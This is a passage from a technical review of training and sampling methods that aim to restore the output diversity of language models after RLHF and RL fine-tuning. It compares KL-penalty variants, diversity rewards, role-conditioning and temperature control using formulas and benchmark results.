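With λ = τ = β, this is the usual optimum. Keeping λ at β and raising τ is the same as adding an entropy bonus to the KL penalty, and it flattens the usual optimum by raising it to the power β/τ. Lowering τ below β sharpens it. Lowering λ alone flattens the distribution if the answer with the highest reward is also the most likely one under the reference model, but it can sharpen the distribution if the reference model gives that answer a low probability.

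The table applies this to the four answers A to D, whose rewards are 1, 1, 1.5 and 0.

| | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = τ = 0.25 | 0.262 | 0.157 | 0.581 | 0.0005 | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| λ = τ = 0.5 | 0.412 | 0.247 | 0.336 | 0.006 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| λ = 0.25, τ = 0.5 | 0.302 | 0.234 | 0.450 | 0.013 | 1.12 | 1.21 |

Raising τ alone gives about as much entropy as doubling the whole penalty, and it loses less reward. It also brings the probabilities of the equally good answers A and B closer together, which no ordinary KL penalty can do. But it also makes D, the bad answer, twice as likely.

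The method also reduces the amplification of majority views. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators preferred coffee but the reference model suggested tea 90% of the time. A model trained with standard RLHF at β = 1 would suggest coffee only 14% of the time. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the reference model's 9:1 odds for tea are raised to the power 0.1, which reduces them to 1.25:1, and the trained model suggests coffee 55% of the time.

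In practice, Slocum and colleagues train on preference pairs with a variant of the DPO loss:

−log σ(τ·log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − λ·log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)])

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, and sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 GSM8K problems. On the hardest problems, the share solved at least once was 10% higher than with standard DPO and 4% higher than with DPO sampled at a raised temperature. The model matched DPO's 128-attempt result in 84 attempts. On easy and medium problems, standard DPO did best, and a larger τ generally lowered accuracy on the first attempt.

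On open-ended requests, Soft Preference Learning had a better trade-off between quality and diversity than raising DPO's sampling temperature, in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. In three of those pairings, however, it did not beat every method that also filters out unlikely tokens, so a developer can get some of the benefit without retraining.

The formula for the optimum cannot fully explain why this works. Slocum and colleagues trained with τ up to 11 times λ and report that the text never became mostly nonsense. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 strings of 100 tokens. Suppose a sensible string has a log-probability of −100 under the ordinary DPO optimum and a nonsense string −1,500. Raising both probabilities to the power 1/11 leaves the sensible string only about 10^55 times as likely, so the nonsense strings together would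 have nearly all the probability. Slocum and colleagues argue that the method preserves the order of responses by probability, but preserving the order does not prevent a vast number of bad responses from outweighing the good ones. The loss compares only responses in the dataset, which contains few random strings, so the trained models were probably far from the optimum, and this seems to have kept the text readable.

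### Replacing the reverse KL

The reverse KL belongs to a family called f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y)·f(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u·log u gives the reverse KL, and f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL. In *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), Wang, Jiang and colleagues used this family to derive alternatives to the DPO loss. Sun and colleagues describe the outcome as a trade, in which the forward KL increases diversity at the expense of alignment quality.

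Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to RLVR in *The Choice of Divergence*. Their method, DPH-RL, first has the original model attempt each training problem eight times. In the main Llama runs, they counted a problem as mastered if at least six attempts succeeded, which was true of about a quarter of the problems. On the other problems, the policy learns from the reward with no penalty. On the mastered ones, it receives no reward, only a divergence penalty that keeps it close to the original model's stored correct answers. With the forward KL, this amounts to supervised training on those answers, so the model keeps practising problems it could already solve.

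They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL, a language for querying databases, on problems from the Bird benchmark. They used a second SQL benchmark, Spider, only for testing. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved with one deterministic answer and the percentage it solved at least once in 16 samples.

| | Bird, one answer | Bird, 16 samples | Spider, one answer | Spider, 16 samples |
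|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

The forward KL did no better than the reverse KL on Bird, but it did better on problems unlike the training data. On Spider, it scored 5 points higher with 16 samples. On six sets of mathematics problems, the average share solved in 8 to 64 attempts was 61% with the forward KL, 48% with the reverse KL, and 60% for the original model. None of the trained models in the table reached the original model's score with 16 samples.

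Li and colleagues measured variety more directly in a separate test. They built a model that solved SQL problems in five styles, trained it further and drew 32 answers to each question. After GRPO with a reverse KL penalty, most answers followed a single style, while training with the forward KL preserved a much wider range of styles. They attribute the difference to the reverse KL's mode-seeking behavior.

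The optimum under the reverse KL would keep five equally successful styles in their original proportions, so the direction of the divergence doesn't by itself explain the result. Unequal success rates or random drift during training could explain it. At a coefficient of 0.01, the value used in the main runs, a style that starts at 20% of answers would reach 99% at the optimum if it succeeded 6 percentage points more often than the others. The test identifies styles by the opening of each answer, so it doesn't show whether the underlying methods differed much.

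GX-Chen and colleagues' doubt about forward KL penalties applies when the reward and the penalty act on the same prompt. DPH-RL separates the two by applying only the penalty to mastered problems, so the policy has no reward to gain there by abandoning an answer. Any divergence would then be smallest when the policy matches the original model's distribution of correct answers, although the forward KL has the practical advantage that training keeps including answers the policy has stopped producing. The comparison with the reverse KL therefore changes both the divergence and whether it is applied separately from the reward. A fairer test would apply the reverse KL to the mastered problems alone, also without a reward.

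The Jensen-Shannon results point the same way. This divergence is bounded, so dropping an answer entirely has only a finite cost. If it replaced the KL penalty in the ordinary objective, with reward and penalty on every prompt, the optimum would be

π(y) = π_ref(y)·E(y)/(2 − E(y)), where E(y) = exp(2(r(y) − c)/β)

and c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the four answers at β = 0.05, this gives A a probability of about one in a billion, compared with 0.00015 under the reverse KL. A divergence that can produce so narrow an optimum nevertheless worked well in DPH-RL, which suggests that the rehearsal of correct answers matters more than the choice of f.

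Rehearsal can lower accuracy with one answer when a developer applies it to all the data. When Li and colleagues used the whole dataset for both parts of the training with the Jensen-Shannon version, the model solved 76.6% of Bird problems in 16 samples, slightly more than the original model, but only 57.4% with one answer, less than with plain GRPO.

Another replacement aims at accuracy and calibration. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, first measured what the ordinary penalty costs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, and without a penalty it solved 61% of problems on a mathematics test, compared with 51% with the reverse KL. The unpenalised model was less reliable, scoring 0.35 instead of 0.48 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and its calibration error was 0.21 instead of 0.125. Their proposed penalty compares the policy with a mixture of itself and the reference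 model:

Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / (a·π(y) + (1 − a)·π_ref(y))]

The mixture is never smaller than a·π(y), so the penalty cannot exceed log(1/a). This lets the policy adopt successful reasoning that is unlikely under the reference model, and they report that it combines the accuracy of unpenalised training with the original model's calibration. But it also weakens the penalty on narrowing. If it were applied to whole responses with a = 0.8, the divergence for a policy that drops 99% of the reference distribution would be 0.22 nats, compared with 4.6 under the reverse KL.

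### Rewarding answers that differ

A developer can also leave the KL penalty unchanged and reward the policy for variety. Sun and colleagues do this with a curiosity bonus. A small network predicts the model's internal state after each token, and the bonus is larger when the prediction is wrong. The policy receives the bonus only when it picks a token other than the most likely one, and the bonus shrinks as the network learns to predict familiar text.

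For Gemma-2B's summaries, the bonus raised the n-gram diversity score from 0.213 to 0.284, recovering 37% of what the model had lost since SFT, and the embedding distance from 0.298 to 0.328, recovering 18%. The average reward rose slightly, from 0.90 to 0.95, so there was no measured loss of quality. The bonus evidently changed wording more than meaning, as one would expect from a reward based on individual tokens.

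*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards differences in meaning instead. Its method, Darling, samples several responses to a prompt and uses a classifier trained on human judgements to identify which pairs have the same meaning. It then multiplies each response's quality reward by the fraction of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. If seven of eight responses make the same joke and the eighth makes a different one, each of the seven receives a seventh of its quality reward and the eighth receives all of it.

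With large groups and no KL penalty, an answer with reward r_i and probability q_i receives r_i·(1 − q_i) on average under this scheme, and training settles where every answer with nonzero probability receives the same average. In the running example, C ends up with a probability of 0.5, A and B with 0.25 each, and D with 0. The better answer remains more common, equally good answers become equally common, and the reference model's probabilities no longer affect the result. However, the result depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the tilted distribution unchanged, but here it would raise D's probability to 19%.

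The table compares several methods, all starting from Llama instruction-tuned models. The first measure is the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, and the second is the percentage of comparisons won on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o judges general quality with a correction for length.

| | Distinct answers, 8B | Win rate, 8B | Distinct answers, 70B | Win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.28 | 31.9 | 2.95 | 44.6 |
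| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7 | 2.31 | 73.3 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely responses | 3.53 | 45.6 | 3.15 | 69.5 |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5 | | |
| Darling | 5.49 | 55.2 | 4.26 | 80.4 |

The method in the third row rewards low-probability responses, an idea close to Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation. It recovered some variety but lowered the win rate by 3 to 4 points. A response can be improbable merely because of its wording, so this reward is a less direct way to get new ideas than comparing the meanings of responses.

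Darling improved both scores, but its sample answers suggest a drawback that the win rate doesn't measure. In one prompt, the user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets and said they didn't need the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After training with Darling, the model named three different shops in four answers but added an explanation each time.

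DivPO, which Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, puts the preference for variety into the training data. It samples many responses to each prompt and scores them for quality and rarity. It then uses DPO to train on pairs in which the preferred response is rare and of high quality, and the rejected one is common and of lower quality. The loss doesn't change, but the implicit reward the model learns now favours rarity as well as quality. In the table, DivPO kept more than twice as many distinct answers as GRPO and had a win rate 5 points lower. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the pairs are chosen, because DivPO uses DPO while GRPO learns from new samples throughout training.

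### Training separate modes

All of these methods make the model more varied on every prompt, including those with one correct answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes a method, MoDA, that uses a short instruction to switch variety on. The instruction, such as "You are role 3", goes before the user's request and assigns one of six roles identified only by number. During training, the model answers each prompt once in every role. Each answer earns a reward for quality, plus a bonus for its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five. An answer gets the bonus only if it reaches a quality threshold based on five responses from the original model. Separate penalties discourage excessive length and switching to another language.

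Users can leave out the role to get one reliable answer, or cycle through the roles to get several options. When the researchers asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with about 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. The next table shows embedding distance and quality on three kinds of open-ended task, with the score before training listed first and the score after training second. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

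| | Distance, no thinking | Quality, no thinking | Distance, thinking | Quality, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 0.22, 0.47 | 4.58, 5.47 | 0.26, 0.80 | 4.90, 3.39 |
| Hypotheses about data | 0.14, 0.55 | 4.03, 3.80 | 0.16, 0.88 | 3.93, 3.71 |
| Ideas for papers | 0.16, 0.18 | 4.25, 3.96 | 0.14, 0.19 | 3.79, 3.68 |

The largest gain in diversity on NoveltyBench came with a drop in quality of almost a third, despite the threshold. When generating ideas for papers, the model lost some quality and became hardly more varied. The threshold only limits the drop in quality as measured by the training reward model on the training prompts.

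One example also shows that an embedding distance can miss similarities between answers and how well they fit the request. When asked to name a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles produced six different books, but these included *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*, which all have "night" in the title. *The Night Fire*, a recent crime novel, also fits the request less well than *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

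In its standard non-thinking mode, the trained Qwen3-8B averaged 73.2% on seven tests of general ability, compared with 62.9% before training. Some of this improvement may come from following the expected answer format. GLM-4-9B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 22% to 85% after the same training, and such a large change is unlikely to come from new mathematical ability. *Forty Shades of Blue* also retrained Qwen3-8B with Darling's original recipe. The average over the seven tests barely changed, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 82% to 55%. This suggests that the recipe can weaken abilities that the creative benchmarks in Darling's own evaluation do not measure.

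Mode-conditioning relies on whoever sends the request to specify a role. If a thousand people ask for a story without specifying one, the method does nothing to make their stories differ. With six equally common roles, the choice of role can add at most log 6, or 1.79 nats, to the entropy of the responses. Any further variety has to come from sampling within each role.

### Matching a target distribution

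Some developers replace or supplement reward maximisation with an explicit target distribution that gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r/α), where α sets how sharply the target favours high rewards. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse*, FlowRL (2025) trains a separate component to estimate the sum that normalises this distribution, then minimises the reverse KL from the policy to the target. RLHF with a KL penalty also minimises a reverse KL to a target shaped by the reward, so FlowRL differs mainly from training without a target distribution.

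*Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that FlowRL will still seek modes because of the direction of the divergence. That follows only if the network can't represent the target or training stops early. The paper's own method, DMPO, is meant to approximate the forward KL. The true forward KL would require samples from the target, which nobody can draw directly, so DMPO works with a group of responses that the policy has already produced. It computes two distributions over the group:

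p_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

q_i = exp(φ_i) / Σ_j exp(φ_j)

where φ_i is the average log-probability per token of response i. The loss adds the mean squared difference between p and q to the ordinary GRPO objective. The squared difference gives more stable gradients than the forward KL, which can become very steep when q_i is close to zero.

But the squared difference lacks the property that made the forward KL attractive, a penalty that grows without bound as the policy's probability for a response in the target approaches zero. It is also symmetric in p and q. For small differences, both KL divergences reduce to ½·Σ (p_i − q_i)²/p_i, so the squared error approximates one no better than the other. DMPO also acts only on responses that the policy still samples, so it can keep two solutions in balance while both appear in the group, but it cannot recover one that has stopped appearing.

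Averaging log-probabilities over tokens weakens the constraint further. Suppose two correct responses of 500 tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.5. Their values of q in DMPO are 0.57 and 0.43, close to the equal split that the target requires, even though the policy makes the first response e^150 times as likely as the second.

The reported gains are therefore hard to attribute to mode-covering. On a benchmark of hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, solutions reached an average quality score of 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On versions with images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%. Accuracy improved by 2.0% on mathematics and by 2.3% on other tasks. These results show no loss of quality, but none of them measures how many different good solutions the model can produce.

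### What sampling temperature can restore

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, whether they belong to good answers or to errors. When asked to choose at random, some instruction-tuned models favor one option by 14 nats. A temperature of 6 would reduce that lead to odds of about 10:1, but it would ruin ordinary text. If the right next token is 20 nats ahead of each of 32,000 alternatives, its probability is 99.99% at temperature 1 and less than 0.1% at temperature 6.

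The damage appears well before that. When Slocum and colleagues sampled stories from a DPO model at temperature 1.4, the doctors' names and families became more varied, but many stories contained strings that were not words. Longer answers are also more likely to go wrong. If each token has a 1% chance of spoiling the answer, only about 5% of 300-token answers will be unspoiled.

Filters reduce the damage by excluding unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If one token still has a probability of 95% after the temperature change, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only that token and removes the alternatives that the higher temperature was meant to restore.

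Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, look instead for positions in the text where variation is safe. They define the sampling risk at a position as the average accuracy lost by sampling the token there rather than taking the most likely one, when the most likely tokens are taken from then on. In one word problem, the most likely continuation gave the price of a pair of football boots as 20 dollars and led to the right total, while an alternative that began with 30 led to a wrong one. Varying the words around the number would have been harmless.

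Troshin and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state how risky it is to sample at each position. At risky positions, the program takes the most likely token, and elsewhere it samples at a high temperature with a filter. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25 samples per problem, this improved the trade-off between accuracy and diversity on three sets of mathematics problems. The difference from the filter alone was small at temperatures of 0.5 or less and larger above that. Diversity was measured by counting different n-grams in correct solutions, so the gain may be in wording rather than in how the problems were solved. Training the classifier requires problems with checkable answers, which makes it hard to extend to stories or advice.

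Unlike mixing in the reference model's log-probabilities, these techniques draw variety only from the tuned model's own distribution for that prompt.

### Can prompting recover what training removed?

Karouzos and colleagues claim that changes at inference alone cannot undo the loss of diversity. This seems to conflict with Verbalized Sampling, which recovered much of the base model's diversity on poems. The two studies used different models and tasks, but their results differ mainly because they tested different interventions. Karouzos and colleagues removed the model's reasoning but did not ask for varied answers, so their result provides little evidence about whether a different request could elicit more variety.

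The experiments in *Forty Shades of Blue* fall between these positions. Giving the model numbered roles before MoDA training made its answers somewhat more varied, but embedding distance after training was 77% higher than with the roles alone. The paper also tested String Seed of Thought, which prompts a model to write a random string and use it to choose its answer. For Qwen3-8B with thinking, this prompt raised the average embedding distance across four tasks from 0.17 to 0.23, compared with 0.70 after MoDA training. It was a poor way to get usable alternatives, because quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 0.46.

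The claim that inference alone cannot help is therefore too strong. If a model includes a good answer in a list, it can still produce that answer, even if it almost never does so when asked for only one. In such a case, training has changed how likely the answer is under an ordinary prompt. But the prompting results don't show that the trained model can still produce everything the base model could, because a varied list can still omit answers that have become inaccessible.

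A direct test would ask each Olmo 3 checkpoint the same questions, each with many known valid answers, and record which of the base model's valid answers the checkpoint can still produce. Each question would be asked both as a request for a single answer and as a request for a list. An answer that is missing from the single responses but appears in the lists was only suppressed under the ordinary prompt. If an answer doesn't appear under many different prompts, that would be evidence that training did more than suppress it, although another prompt might still elicit it.
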